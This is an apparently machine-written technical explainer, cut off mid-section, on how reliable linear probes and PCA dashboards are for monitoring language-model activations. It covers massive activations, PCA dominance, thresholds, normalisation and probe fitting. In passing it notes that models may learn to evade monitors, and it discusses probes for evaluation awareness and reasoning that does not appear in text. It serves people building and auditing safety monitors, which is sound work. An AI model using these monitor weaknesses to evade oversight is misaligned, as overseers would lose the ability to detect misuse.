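# Reliability of linear probes and PCA dashboards for monitoring language model activations

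## What linear probes and PCA dashboards are and what reliability means

A language model computes many intermediate numbers as it turns a prompt into a reply. Activation monitoring means reading some of these numbers while the model runs to catch something its operator cares about, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a conversation in which bad advice could hurt somebody. Two of the simplest tools for this are the linear probe, a small classifier that engineers train to recognise one property, and the PCA (principal component analysis) dashboard, a display of the directions along which the model's internal numbers vary most. Both take little compute, but how reliable they are is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring warns that many of the field's techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are still poorly understood.

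Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace PCA on neural networks back to Jeffrey Elman, who used it in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to find out whether a layer's activations carried information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Monitoring is more demanding than this research, which only had to establish facts about a layer. An operator needs the right answer on one particular conversation out of millions, with few enough false alarms that somebody can look into them.

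### One activation per token and layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each token, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens (the step known as attention) and partly by transforming each vector on its own, and adds the update to what was already there:

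h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + update

Every layer reads from this running vector and adds to it, so engineers call it the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and d = 8,192. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 80,000 activations, or about 655 million numbers. A monitor usually reads only a small part of these. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on this model and read only layer 31. In practice, a few lines of code copy the vector at the chosen layer and leave the model's computation unchanged. The monitor must then reduce a thousand token activations, or a thousand token scores, to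 one number per conversation. This step is called pooling, and common rules take the last token, the mean or the maximum.

### The probe formula

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score s:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of d weights, b is a constant, and w·h means "multiply matching coordinates and add the results". Suppose d = 3, w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. The activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and adding b makes the score 1.0. The activation (0.5, 1, 1) gives 0.75 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.75 and a score of −1.25. If the probe raises an alarm above zero, it flags the first activation but not the second. Many probes also convert the score s to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns 1.0 into 0.73 and −1.25 into 0.22. These numbers can be read as probabilities only if someone has checked that, for example, about 73% of the cases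 scored 0.73 have the property.

Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation h extends along it. The dot product equals the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them, so a score can rise either because the activation points more nearly along w or because it is longer. Doubling the first activation above to (4, −2, 1) raises its score from 1.0 to 2.5 without changing its direction.

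The weights come from labelled examples. An engineer collects text that has the property and text that lacks it, records the activations, and fits w and b so that the two groups score differently. The probe's only information about the property comes from those labels, which a person or a model has to assign. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a language model acting as judge assigns the labels, and passages left without a label are dropped from both training and evaluation. Accuracy in such a setup means agreement with the judge on the labelled passages, and it may be slightly higher than it would be on real traffic.

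### Principal component analysis

PCA needs no labels. Given n activations, first compute their mean μ, then the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

This is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any direction u of length 1, the variance of the activations along u is uᵀCu. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction with the largest variance. PC2 is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on. These directions are eigenvectors of C, so they satisfy Cu = λu, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along u. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

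A dashboard plots each new activation at its coordinates u·(h − μ) on the leading components, and often adds measures of variance or distance. That coordinate is also a weighted sum plus a constant, exactly like a probe score. What separates the two instruments is where the weights come from, and a toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model with d = 3 produces four activations:

- (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 1, 0) from harmful requests
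- (10, −1, 0) and (−10, −1, 0) from harmless ones

The mean is zero and the variances along the three axes are 100, 1 and 0. PC1 is the first axis, which holds 99% of the variance. If the first coordinate separates English prose from computer code, the dashboard will show two distinct clusters unrelated to harm. A probe with w = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0 classifies all four examples correctly, using a direction that holds 1% of the variance. The mismatch between PC1 and harm can be even cruder in real models, where a few coordinates with extremely large values, known as massive activations, can determine PC1 by themselves.

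The probe can also fail in the toy case. If a new kind of request produces the activation (0, 0, 30), its probe score is 0, exactly on the boundary, which doesn't show that the training data contained nothing like it. The main reason to have a dashboard is to find the unexpected, but if it plots only PC1 and PC2 as fitted on the old data, this point appears at the exact centre. It stands out only if the dashboard also measures how far activations lie from the plotted plane.

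*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same divide across the whole study of neural network internals. Researchers either start with a concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it, or take the network apart first and then try to work out what the parts do. Probes follow the concept-first approach, so they can find only what somebody thought to label. PCA starts by taking things apart, so whoever looks at the plot has to interpret it.

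### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A score becomes an alarm when it passes a threshold. Here are invented scores from a probe on 10 harmful and 100 harmless conversations:

| Score | Harmful (10) | Harmless (100) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 3 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 15 |
| below 1 | 1 | 80 |

With the threshold at 3, the probe flags one in 100 harmless conversations. This share is the false-positive rate (FPR). The probe also flags 4 of the 10 harmful conversations, so its detection rate at 1% FPR is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises detection to 70% and the FPR to 5%. Lowering it to 1 raises detection to 90% and the FPR to 20%.

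The most common summary in research papers is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. The table contains 10 × 100 = 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case. If each pair in the same band counts as half, the harmful case scores higher in 905.5 pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.91. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

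The same probe therefore has a high AUROC, 0.91, but misses 60% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless conversations, and most of those pairs include one of the 80 lowest-scoring harmless conversations, which no sensible threshold would flag. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends instead on the few harmless conversations with the highest scores.

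Real probes show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe for detecting high-stakes conversations, which takes a weighted average over tokens, had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At 1% FPR, it detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The 43% appears to come from separate test data, so it is not strictly comparable with the AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. They could still serve as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

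AUROC also doesn't detect a shift that moves every score by the same amount. Suppose an update to the model adds 1 to every score in the table. Every pair keeps its order, so the AUROC stays at 0.91. But the threshold of 3 now flags what a threshold of 2 would have flagged before, so false alarms rise from 1% to 5% of harmless traffic.

### Angles in high dimensions

Probes and principal components are all directions, so people compare them by angle, for example to check whether a deception probe is just PC1 or whether a probe refitted after an update still points the same way. In high dimensions, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular, so an angle near 90 degrees doesn't prove that two directions are unrelated.

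To see why, we can rotate the coordinate system so that the first of two random directions of length 1 lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The first coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, and random pairs form a wide range of angles. With d = 8,192 it is 0.011, and about two thirds of random pairs are within 0.6 degrees of perpendicular.

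If two probes in such a model are 85 degrees apart, their overlap is almost certainly real, because the cosine of 0.087 is about eight standard deviations from the value expected by chance. But the overlap is small. If activations spread evenly in all directions, the two probes' scores would share less than 1% of their variance.

Activations do not spread evenly, though, which weakens the baseline. When a few directions hold most of the variance, vectors built from activations behave like vectors in a much smaller space, with an effective dimension of roughly (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If the effective dimension is 50, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.14, so an angle of 85 degrees is well within what chance produces. An empirical baseline is safer. It comes from repeatedly splitting activations into two random groups, computing the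 direction from one group's mean to the other's, and measuring the angles between the resulting directions.

### Why developers want such monitors, and where they run

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. A developer could have a second language model read every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this might double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed. For Llama-3.3-70B, scoring one token takes 8,192 multiplications, while the model itself needs roughly 70 billion. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

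A newer reason to read activations is that a model's text may leave out more of its work. Developers have so far relied heavily on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that researchers at the AI company Anthropic are worried because more of the work now happens inside the model without appearing in the text. The company found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If reading the text catches less, reading the activations becomes more urgent, but that urgency doesn't make it more accurate.

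Google has publicly reported the most advanced use of probes themselves. Work by Kramár and colleagues contributed to probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini for cyber misuse. Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That warning is about tools that describe activations in text, not about linear probes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's published example, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two language models. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding work, and the versions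 in the paper recover 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions can include things nobody thought to label, which a probe's output cannot, but their details can be false. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king who does not appear in it. A probe can't invent details like this because it produces only a number, but that number can be wrong for reasons that are much harder to see.

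### What a reliable monitor has to get right

Assessing the reliability of a probe or dashboard means answering four questions. Each needs separate evidence, because a monitor can do well on one and poorly on another.

1. Is the property readable? Some weighted sum of the activation has to separate cases with the property from cases without it, on examples that played no part in the fitting. AUROC is a fair measure of this.
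2. Is the score about that property? A probe can do well by picking up something that merely travels with the label. McKenzie and colleagues had to filter their training data because words such as "minor" and "trivial" gave the answer away.
3. Does the alarm work at the chosen threshold? The answer is a pair of numbers, the false-positive rate and the detection rate, and it has to hold on the traffic the monitor will actually see.
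4. Does it still work after a change? Users change, prompts get longer, and developers update models. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* implements one fixed policy for one particular model, and whether it transfers to other deployed systems remains open. People may also set out to evade a monitor, or training may teach a model to, and good results under ordinary use are no guarantee against either.

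## Measuring activation norms and outlier directions first

Before fitting a probe or building a dashboard, an engineer should look at the raw activations, because a few very large values can determine the results of every later measurement. In most language models, a few coordinates at a few tokens hold values thousands of times larger than those around them. These massive activations make activation norms (the lengths of the vectors) very uneven and can dominate the first principal component (PC1). A PCA plot may then mostly show differences in vector length, which are easy to mistake for differences in meaning.

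### Where massive activations sit

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, its activations at one middle layer contain about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. The four largest are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. As a rule of thumb, a value counts as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

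The coordinates stay the same whatever the text. The token positions depend on the model:

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

The values themselves are nearly constant too. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1%. When Sun and colleagues set four of these values to zero while LLaMA2-7B ran, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm, and neither did fixing the massive values at their averages, which changed accuracy by only 0.01 points. So the model depends on the massive values, but they contain almost no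 information about the particular text, which is a problem for a monitor because they are the largest numbers it reads.

### How they arise, and why their direction barely changes

The values appear suddenly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced them to one early layer in each of ten models, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The feed-forward step is the part of each layer that works on each token separately. Before this step, and before attention, the model applies RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In Qwen3-4B the sequence is as follows:

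1. At layer 7, the largest RMSNorm weights before the feed-forward step fall on coordinates where the first token's vector is concentrated. The first token therefore enters that step much larger than the others.
2. The feed-forward step amplifies it again, along a small number of directions.
3. The model adds the result to the residual stream, which carries it through the later layers.

The massive activation depends mostly on the feed-forward step. Shi and colleagues found that it persisted at a smaller size when they removed the RMSNorm before that step. When they removed the feed-forward step itself, large values appeared for a few layers and then faded.

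The exact layer is less settled. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) removed the PC1 component from the output of one feed-forward step at a time in the same model. Removing it at layer 1 raised the prediction loss from 2.6 to 10.9, so much of the signal seems to start there. In GPT-2, the same test on either of the two most likely layers changed almost nothing. Measuring one's own model is safer than copying a layer number from a paper.

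The direction of the massive activation hardly depends on the input. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so if the software always begins a text with the same start marker, the marker's activations are identical in every conversation. Qwen3-4B has no such marker, but Shi and colleagues found that its first token still takes on nearly the same direction after layer 7, whatever the word is. Later layers then do little to change that direction. Adding an update of length 10 to a vector of length 3,000 can turn it by only about 0.2 degrees.

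This constancy is useful to the model. For each token, attention assigns weights that must add up to 1 across that token and the ones before it. After massive activations appear, most of the weight goes to the tokens that have them, a pattern called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens contribute almost the same vector everywhere, so attention in effect adds a constant. They also trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned constant built into its attention. It performed as well as the ordinary version and had no massive activations, which is good evidence that massive activations develop to supply the missing constant.

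### How much variance PC1 takes

A rare value can dominate the variance if it is large enough. Suppose one token in 128 has the value 2,500 in one coordinate, while all other tokens are near zero there. If p is the share of such tokens and M the value, the variance of the coordinate is

p(1 − p)M² = (1/128)(127/128)(2,500²) ≈ 48,400

If another 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to only about 1,024. PC1 then points along the one large coordinate and accounts for 98% of the variance because of less than 1% of the tokens.

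Real models show a similar pattern. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance on PC1 at the middle layer of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, on Wikipedia text. It ranged from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was at least 93% in seven of the ten.

The share also changes sharply between layers. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, it is 5% at the embedding (the vectors before any layer), 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stays above 90% until layer 7 and drops to 45% at layer 10. After the final normalisation, which gives all vectors a similar length, it is 6%. In untrained copies it is 4% to 5% throughout, so the high share comes from training.

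### The dominance factor

Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The usual quality measure is the share of variance the rebuilt activations explain. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

To see how both numbers can be true, let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. Let f₁ be the fraction of PC1's variance that the reconstruction misses, and let f₂ be the fraction it misses of everything else. Errors along perpendicular directions add, so the total fraction missed is

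f = w₁f₁ + (1 − w₁)f₂

One huge direction is easy to rebuild. In these experiments, errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes and

f₂ ≈ f × 1/(1 − w₁)

The multiplier 1/(1 − w₁) is the dominance factor. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.9989 and the factor is about 890. Multiplying the missed 0.037% of total variance by 890 gives the 33%. The factor is 32 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B. Across nine models, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

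PC1 also distorts rankings of directions by importance. Delisle and Tan ranked each autoencoder's directions by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions, then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In five models with a dominant PC1, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 directions reappeared, compared with 47% to 63% of all directions. An autoencoder can build PC1 from many different sets of directions, and each run learns a different set. When they removed PC1 before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared in the affected models. A list of a layer's "most important directions" is therefore hard to trust until someone has repeated the ranking with PC1 removed.

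### What this does to drift measures

On a dashboard that tracks total variance, doubling all the variance outside PC1 raises the total by a fraction 1 − w₁, where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance. That is an easily noticed 30% when w₁ = 0.7, but only 3% when w₁ = 0.97 and 0.1% when w₁ = 0.999. A 0.05% change in the average size of the massive values would also move the total by 0.1%. At a layer with w₁ = 0.999, everything the model computes about the conversation could therefore change substantially with almost no visible change in the chart.

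False alarms are just as likely, because PC1's share depends on text length. If users simply started writing longer prompts, the dashboard would show a large change. In longer texts a smaller share of tokens is massive, so p falls in the formula above. In Delisle and Tan's measurements on Pythia-160M, PC1 held 88% of the variance in chunks of 128 tokens, 67% in chunks of 512 and 33% in contexts of 2,049. The formula predicts almost the same decline. At 88%, PC1 has about seven times the variance of all other components combined. Making massive tokens four times rarer cuts that ratio to 1.8, a share of 64%, and making them sixteen times rarer cuts the share to 31%. Going from 128 to 512 tokens would also cut total variance by about two thirds.

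Similarity measures have the same weakness. According to Sun and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel observed in 2021 that a few coordinates of GPT-2, with values up to 3,000, dominated several standard measures of similarity between activations. Timkey and van Schijndel called them rogue dimensions. Suppose two activations share a component of length 10 in one direction, and each also has a component of length 1 that depends on the text. The cosine between the activations is 1 if the text components are identical, 100/101 (0.990) if they are perpendicular, and 99/101 (0.980) if they are opposite, so it varies by only 0.02 across the full range.

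Subtracting the average activation first solves the problem in this example because every token has the same large component. It doesn't help when only a few tokens have that component, because those tokens still lie far from the average. Using distance doesn't help either, because the average squared distance from the mean is the total variance, and PC1 accounts for a fraction w₁ of that variance.

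### Whether the norm carries the concept

An activation's length can dominate a measurement without carrying any information about the property of interest. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear probes: one on the raw activation, one on the activation scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone.

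Scaling activations to length 1 changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in all 28 combinations. Probes on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, where chance is roughly 50%. On a set of film-review sentences, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on raw activations, 92.4% at unit length and 53.4% on length alone. The information about these concepts is therefore almost entirely in the activations' direction. A property such as "the prompt contains computer code" might behave differently, so the three-way test, which takes minutes, is worth repeating for each new property a team monitors.

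How much the norm varies depends heavily on which tokens one measures. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model:

| Tokens measured | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 8.0% | 7.2% | 52.7% |
| All prompt tokens | 140.0% | 478.8% | 99.6% |
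| Generated tokens | 12.5% | 11.0% | 21.1% |

The figures in the middle row are large mainly because they mix first tokens, which have massive norms, with ordinary ones. Qwen has the most extreme figure in that row and the most dominant PC1. Gemma has the least dominant PC1 of the models that Delisle and Tan measured, but its norms vary far more at the last prompt token, which many monitors read. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma placing extra normalisation steps after its layers' computations.

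Such variation in norm directly affects a raw probe's score. If two Gemma prompts have activations at the same angle to the probe, but one norm is a standard deviation below the mean and the other a standard deviation above, the weighted sum for the longer activation is about three times as large. In Llama it is only 17% larger. Gemma's raw probes were still about as accurate as its unit-length probes, but both were weak, at 72% and 71% on the film-review sentences. The study did not test whether unit length improves detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

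The activation norm can dominate a PCA plot. In a small experiment, *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 short prompts, some coherent and some contradictory or paradoxical. At layer 12, PC1 held 92.2% of the variance at the last prompt token and had a correlation of 0.99995 with the norm, so the plot's main axis was essentially vector length. Scaling the activations to unit length reduced PC1's share to 26.1%. A probe on activations from the same layer could still distinguish coherent from incoherent prompts with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5.

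### Normalisation choices and their limits

Dropping the first token is the simplest remedy. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share without it:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

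Dropping position zero works completely in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start marker, though in Llama a small change in how the software prepares the text undoes the fix. It fails in Pythia and Qwen, which evidently have massive activations at other positions too. In Gemma, dropping all special tokens rather than position zero brought the share down to 14.9%. Padding had probably moved the start marker away from position zero, so code should find the marker by its token ID rather than its position.

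Filtering by norm is more general. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed activations with norms more than 10 times the median. The filter dropped 0.8% of them and reduced PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking at each layer, because a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing at layer 30. The monitor must also skip the same tokens when it runs. When autoencoders trained on filtered GPT-2 activations were run on unfiltered ones, their errors outside PC1 were 77 times as large as the variance they were supposed to explain. A probe that takes the maximum score over all tokens is especially vulnerable, because one unfiltered token with a massive activation can determine the score for the whole conversation.

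Scaling each activation to length 1 needs no stored statistics and barely reduces probe accuracy on the concepts tested so far. Scaling doesn't change an activation's direction, so if all activations share a large component, they still point nearly the same way. Subtracting the mean before scaling removes the shared component.

Per-coordinate standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both statistics should come from the same kind of token that the monitor will read. In the earlier example, the massive coordinate has a standard deviation of about 220 across all tokens. Ordinary tokens that vary by 0.5 in that coordinate vary by only 0.002 after standardising, so any information they had there nearly disappears. Computing the standard deviation from ordinary tokens alone is worse, because it is then 0.5 and the first massive token to reach the monitor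 gets a standardised value of 5,000.

Removing PC1 means subtracting each activation's component along it. If u is PC1 and μ is the mean activation, the new vector is

h − [u·(h − μ)]u

Delisle and Tan trained probes for sentiment, news topic and emotion on eight models with and without this step. Average accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points in every model. Probes given only PC1 reached 38% to 40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for random guessing. Some properties are harder to predict without PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear fit to a token's position in the text explained 95% of the variation with PC1 and 74% without it.

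This subtraction should change only the monitor's copy of the activations, not the running model. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average inside Llama-3.1-8B, prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6, while doing the same to a random direction had no effect. The subtraction also makes little sense where PC1 isn't an outlier. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and removing it brought no benefit.

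### Feature scale and the weight penalty

Normalisation can also change which direction a probe learns. With thousands of coordinates and perhaps a few hundred examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Engineers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights and minimise

prediction error + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Here the w's are the probe's weights (w₁ is no longer PC1's share), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two coordinates separate the classes equally well, but one has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 0.1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the large coordinate needs a weight of 0.01 and the small one needs 10. Their penalties are 0.0001λ and 100λ, a ratio of one to a million. The probe will therefore rely almost exclusively on the large coordinate, solely because of its units.

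In principle, rescaling a coordinate affects a linear probe only if the probe's weights are penalised, because otherwise the weight can shrink or grow to compensate. Standardising each coordinate makes the penalty apply equally to all of them. Lee's probes combined a penalty with per-coordinate standardising.

Scaling activations to unit length can strengthen the effect of the regularisation penalty. If activations have a typical length of 100, scaling makes them 100 times smaller, so the probe needs weights 100 times larger to produce the same output, and the penalty becomes 10,000 times larger. A λ that worked on raw activations can then shrink the weights almost to zero, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that scaling destroyed the signal. Anyone comparing normalisations has to choose λ separately for each.

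### What to record for each layer

These measurements need no labels, apart from the last one, and they are cheap. Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations, which a few hundred ordinary conversations can supply. The text should resemble real traffic in length and pass through the same software, including any start marker. For every candidate layer, the engineer should record:

- the median, 99th percentile and maximum of the activation norm, and its standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, separately for the first token, other prompt tokens, the last prompt token and generated tokens
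- the ten largest coordinate values, with their coordinates, their tokens and their ratio to the median
- PC1's share of the variance and the dominance factor, first on all tokens, then without special tokens, then at unit length
- the same share for short and long conversations
- the correlation between the norm and each activation's position along PC1
- the mean, standard deviations and PC1 that the monitor will use, saved together with the model version
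- the AUROC of the norm alone, once labels exist, as a baseline for the probe to beat

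## Fitting a linear probe and choosing its layer, tokens and direction

After inspecting the raw activations, an engineer can fit a probe in seconds. Choosing the labelled examples, layer, tokens and fitting method beforehand takes most of the work. Each choice can change the probe's direction, sometimes drastically.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared several of these choices on 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3) each contributed a base model, a chat model, and a version of the chat model edited to no longer refuse requests. Each probe was trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to detect harmful intent. Another 50 of each were used to pick the layer, and 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts were used for testing. The best method of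 fitting a probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and detected 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Labelled examples

The ideal training set consists of pairs of texts that differ only in the property being probed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), 16 such pairs were enough to build probes for whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use. The probe direction is the average difference in activations within the 16 pairs. Pairing helps because topic, length and format cancel out, although subtracting one class average from the other gives the same direction.

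They don't cancel when the two classes come from different collections, which is the more common situation. Llorente-Saguer took the harmful training prompts from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt had final punctuation. A classifier that used only the last character had an AUROC above 0.99, so a probe could have scored almost perfectly without information about harm. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from all prompts before fitting anything. Other differences in style may remain, but the probes also reached mean AUROCs of 0.961 to 0.979 on harmful prompts from two other collections, so they probably did not rely mainly on AdvBench's style.

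Often the harmful examples are scarce and the harmless ones plentiful. Suppose each coordinate varies within a class with variance σ². The estimated difference between the class averages then has an error variance of

σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

per coordinate, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. Extra negatives can therefore halve the error, but no more than that.

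*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments with spam probes, trained on 1,750 negatives, and honesty probes, trained on 340. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives instead of a balanced set raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was below 0.01. Doubling the spam positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Increasing them ten- or twentyfold with generated examples made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

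Labels also have to account for what the model can answer correctly. For the honesty probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie. Otherwise the probe would have been trained on honest mistakes labelled as lies.

### Layer

The usual method is to fit a probe at every layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. How much the choice of layer matters depends on the model. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, AUROC exceeded 0.92 from the early layers onwards, so almost any layer would have worked. In Qwen2.5, it was below 0.80 at layers 2 to 20 but reached about 0.97 at layer 22. Scoring activations by their angle to a fitted direction kept AUROC above 0.95 at layers 2 to 20, so the information was present there, but an ordinary weighted sum didn't extract it well.

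A probe's layer should be chosen without using the test data, because the best of 80 layers will look good partly by luck. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) chose the layer for each of ten probes using held-out examples on the original model, then kept that layer fixed for every test on a modified version.

Easy validation data can leave several layers tied for the best score. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that if ten layers all score 1.000, the "best layer" is whichever one the software lists first. Ranking layers by detection rate at a 1% false positive rate would separate them better, but this needs more data than many studies set aside. With 50 harmless validation prompts, a single false alarm already gives a false positive rate of 2%.

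### Token position and pooling

For a linear probe, it makes no difference whether one averages the activations and then computes the score, or scores each token and then averages:

w·(mean of h) + b = mean of (w·h + b)

With max-pooling, the score can depend on whether the probe is applied before or after pooling. Take two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 2) and a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The token scores are 3 and −2, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the largest value of each coordinate first gives (3, 2), which is neither token's activation and scores 1. Llorente-Saguer max-pools each coordinate in this way.

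No pooling rule is best everywhere. EleutherAI, a research group, compared averaging over tokens (mean pooling) with using only the last token on two models with about 2 billion parameters. Mean pooling generally did better on one collection of datasets and the last token on another. Mean pooling dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens, while the last token works only if the information has reached that position. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the last-token probe was near chance at all but the first few layers of one of six models, Nemotron3-49B, so the study added an average over all prompt tokens. A last-token probe can also miss harmful requests in unusual formats.

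Which token comes last depends on the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message. In a raw prompt, the last token is whatever word ends the sentence. With the template, it is a fixed marker just before the model starts its reply. On Llorente-Saguer's four chat models, this changed detection at 1% FPR considerably:

| Input and pooling | Mean detection rate at 1% FPR |
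|---|---|
| Raw prompt, last token | 69% |
| Raw prompt, maximum of each coordinate | 81% |
| Prompt in chat template, last token | 91% |

### Three ways to compute the weights

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the positive and negative classes, and let S be the covariance matrix within the classes, averaged over both. The mean-difference direction is

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The whitened mean difference, also known as the linear discriminant, corrects for how the activations spread:

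w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

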